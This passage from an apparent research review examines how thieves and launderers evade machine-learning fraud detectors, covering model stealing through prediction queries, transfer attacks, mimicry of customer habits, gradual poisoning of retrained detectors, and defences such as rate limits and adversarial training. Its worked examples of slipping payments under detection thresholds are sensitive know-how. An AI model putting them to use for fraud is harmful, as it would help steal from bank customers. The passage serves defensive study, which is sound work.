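| Method | Open-box | Partial: training data | Closed-box |
|---|---|---|---|
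| Repeated steps of shrinking size | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Repeated steps of fixed L2 length | 20.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepFool | 30.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Longari and colleagues conclude that knowing the exact model helps an attacker far more than having its training data, which helped little more than having no inside information. Similarly, in the bank experiment, the attacker who had only the bank's training data did no better than the closed-box attacker.

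Both experiments probably understate the value of training data. In each, the closed-box attacker had other data from the same source (the same bank, or another part of the same recordings), which was nearly as good. In the car study, the attacker with the training data also never used a substitute of the target's own design, although a real attacker could try several designs. Longari and colleagues report that sharing a design generally gave the closed-box attacker no noticeable advantage. But in one of their attacks, which pushed a signal down to zero, messages crafted with a substitute of one predictor's design, trained on different data, lowered that predictor's recall by 35 points, as much as those crafted with the exact model. The same messages lowered the other three predictors' recall by only 18 to 20 points.

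A poor substitute can even harm the attacker. When the attacker had the training data but used the more complex autoencoder as a substitute, the altered messages were slightly easier to detect on average than the originals. This supports secrecy, because an attacker who can't test the messages beforehand doesn't know whether the changes make them easier to detect.

The open-box attacks on cars were also much less successful than those in the bank experiment, which had a 100% success rate. The recall figures for the car attacks include messages that the attacker failed to disguise, while the bank attacker held back payments that would have failed. Some of the car messages that passed had become so similar to normal traffic that they would no longer have had the intended effect.

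### Rebuilding a model from its outputs

A bank can't rely on keeping its model closed if outsiders can reconstruct it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how easily this can happen when a model returns probabilities. A logistic regression converts its score *s* into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so an attacker can recover the score as

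*s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The rest works as it does with visible scores, with one query for each weight and one for the constant. The three-feature detector from the earlier examples, with *s* = 1.2*a* + 0.8*b* + 1.5*c* − 2.0, takes four queries:

| Input (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Probability | Recovered score | Probability to one decimal | Recovered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.00 | 0.1 | −2.20 |
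| (1, 0, 0) | 0.3100 | −0.80 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.2315 | −1.20 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.50 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

The first row gives the constant, and subtracting it from each of the other rows gives the weights. With unrounded probabilities, the copy is exact. With probabilities rounded to one decimal place, the weights come out as 1.35, 0.81 and 1.79, and the constant as −2.20. This rough copy is still good enough for evasion. If the attacker uses it to plan the smallest L2 change to the input (2, 1, 1), the altered input has a true score of −0.14 and passes.

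Decision trees need a different method. Each leaf tends to return a distinctive confidence value, so the attacker can tell when a change to the input has moved it to another leaf, and can then search for the threshold at which the switch happens.

Tramèr and colleagues tried these methods on models they trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. They copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 1,485 queries, which would cost about $0.15, and a decision tree for German credit data on BigML's service with 1,150 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Amazon's service also transformed the raw data before scoring it, for instance by sorting numbers into ranges, and the researchers worked out the ranges from changes in the output.

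Hiding a model's probabilities increases the number of queries needed to copy it but doesn't prevent copying. An attacker who saw only labels needed an average of 827 queries to build a copy of a two-class linear model that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs. Neural networks took an average of 108,200 queries to copy with similar agreement.

More recent attacks also work on random forests, which are common in fraud detection. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that copies a model by querying varied combinations of a few real records and searching between records of different classes for the boundary. With at most 1,000 queries, its copies of random forests agreed with the originals on 91% of test records in a crop dataset and 73% in a dataset of handwritten digits. The attacker received probabilities, had some data from the same population and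 knew the type of model.

These results apply most directly to a company that sells fraud scores through an online service, where a customer can submit invented transactions. A thief who sees only whether a bank accepts a payment would have to risk hundreds of real payments to copy even a linear model. But the thief may not need a copy, since the attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* learned to evade a neural network within a few hundred attempts without copying it.

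### Other ways a closed model leaks

Special hardware doesn't fully protect a detector's secrecy either. Some processors have a sealed area, called an enclave, that is designed to hide a program's data even from the computer's owner. *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes how to copy decision trees from enclaves through side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing. This threat matters most when a vendor installs a detector in an enclave on someone else's machines.

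The bank's own actions also reveal something about its detector. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, model money launderers who see which transactions the authorities froze in the past, infer the detection policy, and respond by splitting transactions or using new accounts and routes. The launderer weighs the expected value of the laundered money against

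(probability of detection, given past freezes) × (cost of detection)

The model describes how launderers might reason, and Ni and colleagues illustrate it with 1.4 million synthetic transactions. The model is not evidence of how well real launderers can infer a bank's rules.

An insider can leak the whole model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that this is more a problem of the organisation's general security than of the model, since technical staff with that much access might be able to bypass the detector. That is a good reason to restrict and monitor access. But permission to read a model doesn't always include permission to change it or to release payments, and a former employee can sell a copy to people who have stolen accounts but no access to the bank's systems. If a vendor supplies the same detector to many banks, criminals can justify spending more to steal it, since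 one copy may help against many of them.

Security engineers have long advised against relying on the secrecy of a system's design. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. By this principle, a bank could treat its model's parameters as the key and publish the rest, but parameters make a poor key because they are hard to replace after a leak. The owner of a cipher can choose a new random key unrelated to the old one, whereas a bank that retrains its detector uses much of the same data and looks for the same kinds of fraud, so the new parameters are likely to resemble the old ones.

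Secrecy can also hinder defenders. Carmakers don't publish which bits of a message carry which signal, and Longari and colleagues say this makes detectors harder to design. They still managed to sort the bits into types, such as sensor readings, counters and checksums, by observing how often each bit changed.

### What secrecy still achieves

Keeping a detector secret reduces evasion, but many attacks still succeed. In the bank experiment, an attacker without access to the model used transfer to get about 60% of the submitted payments past the random forest. The attacker's data came from an earlier period at the same bank, which suggests that the bank's patterns of fraud and ordinary spending had not changed enough to make older data useless.

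The best argument for secrecy is that an attacker's knowledge of the model costs money and goes out of date. Suppose the bank retrains the three-feature detector, and the weight of *a* rises from 1.2 to 1.3 while that of *b* falls from 0.8 to 0.7. An attacker with the old model who makes the smallest L2 change to the input (2, 1, 1) expects a score of 0, but the new model gives about 0.05 and flags it. If the attacker uses an L2 budget of 2 instead of 1.87, the new score is −0.14 and the input passes. Retraining therefore stops attacks that only just succeed, but an attacker can make up for a small change in the model by changing the input slightly more than the old model requires.

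Retraining also limits how long an attacker has to recover the cost of learning about the model. In a hypothetical case, a copy of the model costs €5,000 and raises the success rate of attempted €200 payments from 60% to 100%, which earns the thief an extra €80 per attempt on average. If weekly retraining makes each copy useless, the thief has to attempt 63 payments a week from stolen accounts to break even. This supports the argument of Lunghi and colleagues that obtaining a detector's weights isn't worthwhile for ordinary card fraudsters. For an insider planning one transfer of €1 million, €5,000 would be a minor expense.

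A bank should therefore keep its model secret but test it as if attackers already had it. Publishing the model would make evasion easier for many thieves, but a detector that works only because nobody has seen it could fail after a single leak.

### When a hidden rule hurts the institution

Secrecy can also harm the people whom the institution wants to accept. This problem belongs to strategic classification, the study of people who change their features to get a better decision. For example, a loan applicant might open extra credit cards to raise a credit score without becoming more likely to repay. Researchers in this field usually assume that applicants know the rule, and they design rules that still work when applicants respond to them.

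Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when the institution uses such a rule but hides it, so that applicants have to guess it from other people's results. They define the price of opacity as

price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule published

A small invented example shows how this price arises. A bank has 100 loan applicants with scores from 0 to 99, one at each score. Those who start at 50 or more will repay. Anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points, and applicants do so only if they believe it will get them a loan. The table compares a bank that allows for this, by setting the threshold at 60, with one that sets it at 50:

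| Bank's threshold | Threshold applicants believe in | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60, published | 60 | none |
| 60, hidden | 55 | 10 good applicants refused |
| 60, hidden | 64 | 4 good applicants refused |
| 50, published | 50 | 10 bad applicants approved |
| 50, hidden | 45 | none |
| 50, hidden | 55 | 5 bad applicants approved |

When the bank publishes its threshold of 60, applicants who start between 50 and 59 raise their scores to 60 and get loans, while those below 50 can't reach it. If applicants believe the threshold is 55, those who start between 50 and 54 stop at 55, and those between 55 and 59 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank refuses them all. The true and guessed thresholds give different results for only five scores, but ten good applicants miss out on loans because of the wrong guess. Ghalme and colleagues call this wider group the enlargement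 set.

In the first three rows, the price of opacity is 10 or 4 percentage points. In the last three it is negative, because a bank that hasn't allowed for gaming does better if applicants guess wrongly. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where the price was negative. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits them with first showing that the price can be positive, which means an institution may make fewer errors by publishing its rule.

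Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper to measure how much hiding the decision rule raises the error rate. Their simulated applicants could change six features, such as the amount requested and their credit card use. When applicants learned from only a few other people's results, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 results each, the increase was still about 4 points. Applicants with few connections on the platform's social network had less to learn from, so secrecy could put them at a disadvantage. The experiment judged decisions against Prosper's risk grades rather than actual repayments, so it doesn't show how much money a lender would lose.

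The result applies less directly to fraud detection. A bank wants good loan applicants to know how to qualify, but it doesn't want thieves to know how to avoid detection, and it benefits when they guess wrong. Genuine customers also rarely adjust their payments to suit a detector, though some do, for instance by splitting a large transfer because the bank blocked an earlier one. If the split transfers look more suspicious than the original, an honest customer triggers another alert because the rule is hidden.

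### Explaining decisions to customers

Several laws limit what a bank can keep secret. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires a bank that refuses a payment to tell the customer and, if possible, give the reason, unless another law forbids it. Anti-money-laundering laws, for example, forbid a bank from telling customers that it has reported them to the authorities.

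These duties don't require a bank to publish its model. In a February 2025 ruling on a case about an Austrian credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people must receive an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. The practical question is therefore how much such an explanation helps an attacker.

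Magara and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use explanations from two widely used programs, SHAP and LIME, to choose queries for building a copy of a model. Both programs estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. LIME also puts each value in a range, such as "amount between €200 and €450". Choosing features by their ranked contribution worked no better on average than choosing them at random. Using the edges of LIME's ranges worked better, raising the copy's agreement with the target model by an average of 6.7 percentage points and by as much as 41.

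However, by default these edges depend only on the data, because LIME divides each feature's values into four groups of equal size. An attacker with similar data can calculate almost the same edges, and in the experiment the attacker's edges worked just as well. The service's edges were clearly better, by about 5 points, only when the attacker had no examples of most classes. Withholding the ranges therefore gave little protection against attackers with good data. These findings concern copying a model, but Magara and colleagues cite other research in which feature rankings made evasion itself easier.

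Counterfactual explanations are riskier. They state what would have changed the decision, for example "we would have accepted this payment if it had been below €300". A bank looking for the nearest counterfactual solves the same problem as an open-box attacker looking for the smallest evasive change. For the three-feature detector and the input (2, 1, 1), with *c* fixed, the nearest counterfactual changes (*a*, *b*) to approximately (0.44, −0.04). This gives the attacker an input on the threshold, and the changes to *a* and *b* reveal the ratio of their weights. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) reports exact copies of random forests built from such explanations. Magara and colleagues point out that the method needs the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses, which real services rarely provide.

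A bank can reduce the conflict by choosing what to explain and to whom. It can say "The beneficiary was new and the amount was unusual for you", which explains to an honest customer what happened without stating a limit. The bank can also confirm the customer's identity through a separate channel before giving details, since the person asking may be the thief.

### Defences against each kind of attacker

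Defences that hide the detector's outputs or make them less precise mostly affect closed-box attackers, while defences that change how the detector classifies inputs can also work against an attacker who has a copy of it.

| Defence | Closed-box attacker with queries | Attacker with the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser outputs | slower | no effect | less information for honest users |
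| Delayed answers | slower | no effect | losses continue during the delay |
| Rate limits | slower | no effect | refusals for busy customers |
| Randomised threshold | less certain | needs a larger change | more errors near the threshold |
| Detection of related queries | risks exposure | no effect | records to store, and false alarms |
| Adversarial training | harder | harder | possible loss of accuracy |
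| Robust trees | harder | harder | fewer ordinary frauds caught |
| Features outside the attacker's control | harder | harder | weak protection for new customers |

#### Limiting what attackers learn

Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding protected some decision trees more, because it made different leaves return the same value. A bank that shows customers only whether a payment went through already gives the coarsest output, a label alone.

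In Ni and colleagues' model, freezing a transaction prevents an immediate loss, but it also alerts the launderers and removes the transaction from the data the detector later learns from. Waiting to freeze it would better hide the reason for the freeze and preserve more data, but the money might be gone by then.

If a bank limits each account to 20 payments a day, an attacker who needs 827 labels to copy a linear model would need about 41 days with one account, or a single day with 42 accounts. The limit therefore works best against thieves with few accounts. It does nothing against the attackers in the bank experiment, who planned their payments without querying the detector.

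If the bank draws a new threshold at random between −0.5 and 0.5 for each payment, a payment with a score of 0.25 passes a quarter of the time, and an attacker searching for the boundary gets inconsistent answers. The attacker can estimate the odds by repeating the query, but each repetition risks an alert. An attacker who knows the range can lower *a* and *b* by 1.6 each instead of 1.35, which brings the score of the input (2, 1, 1) to −0.5, so the payment always passes. Randomising the threshold also means the bank sometimes flags genuine payments just below its old threshold and passes frauds just above it.

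**Detecting related queries.** Attacks that search for a classifier's decision boundary submit many similar inputs, which ordinary users rarely do. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* measures how conspicuous this probing is and argues that simple monitoring could stop many existing attacks. Researchers have since defeated several such monitors by making the queries look less alike. A bank's monitor would also have to compare payments across accounts, because a thief may use each stolen card only once.

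#### Making evasion harder even with the model

**Adversarial training** improved the neural network's results in FraudBench. Longari and colleagues cite a study of another type of car network in which an attack cut a detector's recall to as little as 2%, and retraining on altered examples restored it to nearly 98%. That recovery doesn't show how well the detector would resist an attacker who adapts to the retrained version. Longari and colleagues also warn that retraining may move the decision boundary enough to cause more false alarms, which could make a car's detector unusable. In a bank, extra false alarms would use up the alert budget.

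Ordinary training builds a decision tree from the comparisons that best separate fraud from genuine payments in the training data. Suppose every fraud is between €510 and €540 and every genuine payment is below €500. "Amount above €500" separates them perfectly, but a thief can avoid it by taking €50 less. A comparison based on the customer's past payments catches only 80% of the frauds, but the thief can't change those payments. Robust training tests each comparison against frauds altered as much as a set budget of changes allows, so it selects the second one. The choice of budget matters, because the trees that Kantchelian and colleagues retrained resisted only the kind of change used in the retraining.

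The random forest in *FRAUD-RLA* became much harder to evade when the attacker could not control the customer and terminal features. Such features protect new customers less because the bank has little history for them. A bank that relies too heavily on these features may also discard useful evidence. Longari and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit a narrow selection of features by choosing an attack that affects none of them. For example, a detector that looked only at a customer's past payments could not tell a €20 transfer from a €20,000 one.

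## Whether anomaly detectors in finance are especially exposed

The claim that anomaly detectors in finance are especially exposed to evasion makes two comparisons. One is between anomaly detectors and supervised classifiers that score the same payments. The other is between finance and other fields where people attack classifiers, such as spam filtering, network security and image recognition. The argument for the claim has five premises:

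1. A successful evasion pays the attacker directly, and the attacker learns whether it worked.
2. Fraud is rare, and investigators can check only a few payments.
3. An attacker can get past a detector of unusual behaviour by behaving in a usual way.
4. Behaviour changes, so banks retrain their detectors on data that may contain undetected fraud.
5. The attacker chooses some of the detector's inputs.

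The premise about usual behaviour concerns anomaly detectors in particular. The other four apply to every kind of fraud detector, so they mainly support the comparison between finance and other fields.

### Direct rewards and costly attempts

A thief whose payment goes through is much closer to getting money than a spammer who gets past a filter, because the spammer still needs someone to read the message and buy something. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, advise most companies against paying for attack-resistant models but make an exception for banks because the high potential reward makes attacks a continuous threat.

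A fraudster can also compromise many cards and make payments with them to find out what the model accepts as genuine. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) describe this brute-force approach in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*. The bank would block some of the cards, but a fraudster with enough of them might get past a detector that isn't state of the art.

An attacker who probes a fraud detector can lose a card or an account with each attempt, and delayed alerts make the detector's responses hard to interpret. Using each card only once gives clearer responses but requires more cards. Lunghi and colleagues point out that an attacker with unlimited cards could avoid these problems, but they leave open how many cards a realistic attack would need.

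Attackers also have to commit to each payment as the opportunity arises. Lunghi and colleagues describe earlier research that compares this to the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. Someone attacking an image classifier, however, can revise a photograph for as long as they like before submitting it. Attackers therefore have a stronger motive in finance than in most fields, but fewer chances to practise.

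### Rare fraud and few reviews

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its investigators can check only the 10,000 highest-scoring payments. If 900 of the frauds are among those 10,000, recall is 90% but precision is only 9%, because the other 9,100 payments they check are genuine. The remaining 100 frauds are among the 990,000 payments that no investigator checks.

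Evasion would barely change the investigators' work. If thieves disguised their payments well enough that only 500 frauds reached the top 10,000, precision would fall to 5%, and false alarms would rise from 9,100 to 9,500. The bank couldn't tell from its alerts alone whether thieves had become better at evasion or fraud had become less common, because it would also find 500 frauds if there were only 556 in total and it caught 90% of them.

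Fraud can be much rarer than in this example. The Paypers, a payments news site, gives official figures for the European Economic Area in the first half of 2023, when fraud made up 0.015% of card payments by number and 0.003% of credit transfers. The table applies the same recall and the same number of reviews to these rates:

| Type of payment | Frauds per million | Frauds caught at 90% recall | Precision with 10,000 reviews |
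|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1,000 | 900 | 9% |
| Card payments | 150 | 135 | 1.35% |
| Credit transfers | 30 | 27 | 0.27% |

A bank with so little fraud would probably check fewer payments, which would raise the threshold and give a thief more room below it.

Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions to set an upper limit on how many attacks it could be missing. When fraud is rare, that limit is very high relative to the actual amount of fraud. If the bank in the example checked 1,000 random payments from the 990,000 it normally ignores, it would expect to find 0.1 frauds. If it found none, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of the unchecked payments were fraudulent, so it could still be missing almost 3,000 frauds.

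Customers are a better source of information than random checks, because many of them notice missing money. In Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them*, Andries Maritz of the authentication company Entersekt says that some customers report fraud within minutes, but that criminals may control an account for weeks or months before moving any money.

Money laundering often gives no account holder a reason to complain. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an artificial dataset for testing laundering detectors. It notes that real labels are incomplete because much laundering goes undetected and confirming a case takes an expert investigation. A bank may therefore have no sign that a launderer evaded its detector.

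The rarity of fraud is a reason to think that bank detectors are more exposed than an image service whose users can immediately see a wrong answer. It doesn't clearly distinguish finance from network security, where staff also look for a few attacks among a lot of ordinary traffic.

### Mimicry and its limits

An anomaly detector flags unusual behavior, so an attacker can evade it by imitating the customer's normal behavior. Mimicry, as this is called, requires only a rough knowledge of how the customer behaves, not access to the model, its scores or a substitute model.

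Suppose a customer makes ten payments a month, averaging €80 with a standard deviation of €30. The detector flags any payment above €170, which is three standard deviations above the average, and any month with more than 19 payments. It would flag a thief who sends €4,000 at once, but a thief could add nine payments of €170 to the customer's usual ten and take €1,530 without triggering an alert. If the bank also flagged monthly totals above €1,500, the thief could take only €700 undetected, because the customer's own payments total €800.

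A thief who imitates the customer's usual behaviour can therefore take only a limited amount from each account, and less from one that is watched more closely. The thief can use more accounts to make up for this, but each one takes money or effort to obtain. A perfect imitation would earn the thief nothing, because the money would go to the customer's usual beneficiaries. Malware that hijacks a customer's own transfer comes close to perfect imitation, because it can keep the amount, time and device the same and change only the destination.

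A bank or shop can also set its threshold by the amount at risk. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. An order with price *v* passes if its estimated probability of fraud is below

1 − (*vd* − *c*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*)

where *m* is the profit margin, *d* is the share of the price lost if the order is fraudulent, *c* is the cost of an investigation and *f* is the cost of annoying an honest customer. With invented values of *m* = 0.1, *d* = 0.9, *c* = €5 and *f* = €20, a €50 order passes if its probability of fraud is below 0.43, while a €500 order must be below 0.14. A thief has more room with small orders but gains less from each.

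#### Comparison with supervised classifiers

A supervised classifier can learn that some normal-looking payments are suspicious. If thieves often send ordinary amounts to new beneficiaries soon after a password change, a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn to flag that combination, even if each part of it is common. An anomaly detector gives the combination a high score only if it is rare. This is a good reason to expect anomaly detectors to be more exposed to mimicry, although a supervised classifier may miss a scheme that doesn't appear in its training data.

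Experiments don't show how large the difference is between anomaly detectors and supervised ones. In the Milan studies, the profile-based detector BankSealer missed most disguised frauds, but in one study it also missed most ordinary frauds. *FRAUD-RLA* tested the mimicry attack only on supervised detectors, which stopped most attempts in the harder setting. These studies used different data and attackers.

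The comparison also matters less if the anomaly detector isn't a bank's only protection. Lunghi and colleagues say supervised methods are more common partly because unsupervised ones struggle to cover everything that legitimate customers do. Mimicry also isn't unique to finance, since the idea comes from intrusion detection, where David Wagner and Paolo Soto described mimicry attacks in 2002.

#### Laundering that looks routine

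Butvinik, Yakobi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Deceit*, argue that money laundering is rarely anomalous, because launderers repeat deliberate routines that look plausible at each step. In one of their examples, an account with odd transactions is innocent, while an account with unremarkable transactions is part of a laundering chain. Butvinik and colleagues propose looking for patterns of transfers between accounts instead of unusual accounts.

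This argument is conceptual, and a launderer can also disguise a pattern. Money can reach the same place through several accounts that send it to one collector or through a chain of accounts that pass it along. A detector that looks for only one of these patterns would miss the other.

Chen and colleagues tried to build a harder test for such detectors. They altered real laundering patterns by adding intermediaries, merging or splitting accounts, and adjusting amounts and times. A trained detector scored each version, and their program favoured changes that made the laundering harder to detect. They placed the resulting patterns among about 3 million simulated transactions between 50,000 people and businesses. Detectors did much worse on this dataset than on older ones built from fixed templates.

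Part of that drop occurred because the program selected patterns that were hard to detect. The result shows that template-based tests can make detectors look more robust than they are, though real launderers may not disguise their transfers as well as the program did.

Chen and colleagues also gave each account holder a profile, including socio-economic details, so that a detector could look for transactions that were unusual for that customer. A monthly transfer of €5,000 may be common across the bank but strange for a student. When a detector uses more information about each customer, a launderer has to match the habits of a particular person or business more closely.

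### Drift and retraining

Customers' habits change, so a detector that never adapted would raise more and more false alarms. But a detector that adapts to recent payments can also adapt to undetected fraud among them.

For example, a detector might flag any payment above twice the average of the customer's last ten. If those payments were all €100, the limit is €200. A thief sends exactly €200, which is not flagged and raises the average to €110 and the limit to €220. A second payment of €220 then raises the limit to €244, and a third of €244 raises it to about €273.

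Paladini, Monti and colleagues studied a more sophisticated version of this attack in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. Their simulated attacker planned payments that resembled the victim's own, tested them on a substitute model, and submitted those that the model accepted. If the bank's detector also accepted them, they entered its training data as genuine, and the attacker could gradually take larger sums. The experiments combined real transfers from two bank datasets with synthetic frauds, and the attacker had thirty victims.

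With full knowledge of the detector, the attacker stole up to €1 million undetected. With partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attacks 55% to 91% of the time, but often late. The attacker still stole an average of €41,995 to €388,342, and some attacks lasted a couple of months. These sums include what the attacker gained from ordinary evasion, so they don't show how much the corrupted training data added.

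Defences that remove outliers from the training data don't help much here, because the attacker's payments are designed to resemble the customer's own. Paladini and colleagues instead altered genuine payments to create artificial frauds, then added the ones their detector missed to the training data, labelled as fraud. Against attackers without full knowledge, this sometimes stopped the theft completely, and in less successful cases it reduced the average amount stolen by 32% to 96%. Against an attacker who also knew about the defence, the reduction was 18% to 84%. One type of detector improved less and sometimes got worse.

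The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. For the invented bank with 9,100 false alarms, an 83% increase would add about 7,500 payments to check, more than its investigators could handle.

Thieves would find it much harder to corrupt a model shared by all customers than a profile of one customer, where three payments can noticeably change an average of ten payments. Lunghi and colleagues consider poisoning a shared model extremely difficult, even for many fraudsters working together, because a production system handles so many transactions. They add that a detector which gives extra weight to recent data may be easier to influence. Customers who dispute the thieves' payments also give the bank a chance to correct its data.

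#### How retraining hurts the attacker

Retraining shortens the useful life of an attacker's knowledge, as the earlier example of a stolen model showed, and slow testing shortens it further. Suppose a thief needs 300 test payments to learn how a detector behaves. With ten new cards a day, each used once, the testing takes 30 days. If the bank retrains every week, the results come from at least four versions of the model. Evasion research usually assumes that attackers finish before the model changes enough to matter, but Lunghi and colleagues argue that limited cards and delayed feedback make this assumption doubtful for fraud.

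*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) applies similar reasoning to network attack detectors, and criticises earlier reviews for ignoring that modern models keep changing. Raff and colleagues recommend retraining to limit how long an attack remains useful, although they call a quarterly schedule slow.

Amazon's system updates itself continuously. Butler and colleagues report that fraudsters "poke" at the system to look for gaps, and that their orders then tend to collect just below the level that triggers an investigation. When the true nature of an order becomes known, the system therefore gives it a weight of

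β*e*^(−α*D*)

where *D* is its distance from the decision boundary and α and β are adjustable settings. With α = 2 and β = 1, an order at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.82, while one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. The system thus learns most from the orders that a probing fraudster would be likely to place. It can do so only after someone has identified the fraud, so it would help less against laundering that nobody reports.

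Retraining favours the bank if the bank learns about missed frauds faster than the attacker learns about the new model. This is often true of card fraud, because customers check their statements. It is less likely to be true of money laundering or small thefts that customers overlook.

### Inputs beyond the attacker's reach

A thief controls only the raw details of a payment, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel of a photograph. The thief also cannot see some of the detector's other inputs, such as a measure of recent fraud at a payment terminal, which Lunghi and colleagues mention.

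By this measure, fraud detectors are less exposed than image classifiers, but the FraudBench results suggest this protection depends on which features the model relies on.

Thieves can get around some of these limits by choosing their victims. A thief can't change a cardholder's past spending, but one with 200 stolen cards and some knowledge of the owners' habits can look for the few who often buy expensive electronics. A thief can also try different terminals.

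### Rules, authentication, delays and investigation

A payment that evades the model may still fail another check. Suppose fixed rules pass 80% of a thief's payments, the model passes 60%, and customer authentication passes 30%. If the three results were independent, about 14% would pass all three. But they aren't always independent. If the thief persuades the customer to approve the payment, authentication passes every time, and the share rises to 48%.

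Authentication works best when the thief and the customer are different people. EU law generally requires "strong customer authentication", which combines two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank jointly reported that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require such checks (EBA, 2025). Merchants inside and outside the area may differ in other ways, so authentication may not explain the whole gap.

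Criminals have responded by looking for exempt payments or manipulating customers into authenticating fraudulent ones. In the same official data, manipulation of the payer accounts for more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Payment Expert (2025) observes that authentication can confirm who is making a payment but not whether someone is deceiving them.

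When a criminal manipulates a customer into making a payment, the payment also looks more normal to an anomaly detector, because the customer uses their own device in their usual location and passes the security checks. The criminal gets this advantage without studying the detector, although the amount and the beneficiary may still be unusual.

Payment delays give a bank time to check a suspicious transfer before the money leaves. But European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem* reports that since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to settle instant transfers within ten seconds. An investigator can't call a customer in that time, so the bank has to rely on automated checks.

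Investigating a payment after it is made can stop later thefts and uncover earlier ones, but it may not recover the money. According to the EBA, customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024. A bank that bears little of the loss has less financial reason to improve its controls.

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations should try such measures before paying for an attack-resistant model, which is expensive to train and usually less accurate. Their cost model assumes that every attack fools an ordinary model, while a resistant model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. Leaving aside training costs, the resistant model is worthwhile if its loss of accuracy is smaller than

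*rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*)

where *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, and *r* is the cost of a missed attack relative to an ordinary error. With *A* = 99% and *p* = 0.1%, the acceptable loss is about 0.1 percentage points if all errors cost the same. If a missed attack costs 100 times as much, it is about 9 points.

This formula doesn't account for how many alerts a bank can investigate. A 9-point loss of accuracy could mean 90,000 more errors per million payments, nine times as many as the invented bank's investigators could check. So even if missed attacks are expensive, a bank may not be able to use a resistant model that raises many more false alarms.

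### What real attackers do

The best evidence about real evasion comes from phishing, in which criminals set up fake websites to steal passwords. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, used data from a security company that detects such sites with deep learning. In July 2022, the company's detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a few of the rest and found evasion techniques that had been in use for decades.

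The sample leaves out the most successful evasions. A page that the detector classified as legitimate with high confidence would not have gone to the experts, so a well-computed attack could be missing from the data. The study shows that simple methods can make a modern detector's output uncertain, but it can't rule out that some attackers use more sophisticated ones.

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved gradients or computed adversarial examples. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same lack of evidence for network intrusions, and says that the most practical attacks there are blind changes, which require no access to the model and no queries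 to it.

One reason is that relying on human expertise can take fewer resources than relying on computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a closed-box detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the winners may have spent more time to use fewer queries. Researchers seldom count that time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money.

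Real systems also have several layers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, where the first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. Evading only that model doesn't help an attacker whose account an earlier layer has already blocked.

#### Cases in banking

Neither Apruzzese and colleagues' search nor Raff and colleagues' review of eight supposedly real-world attacks found a public case of computed evasion against a bank's fraud detector. The closest case in the review involved a Chinese government tax office. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. They deceived a machine-learning system for money, but that system verified identities rather than scoring payments.

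The same review includes a computed attack on Proofpoint's commercial spam filter. The attackers collected information that the filter added to emails, used it to train a copy, and found messages that evaded both. The case was a disclosed vulnerability, not a known crime, but it shows that computed evasion can work on a commercial product that reveals its scores.

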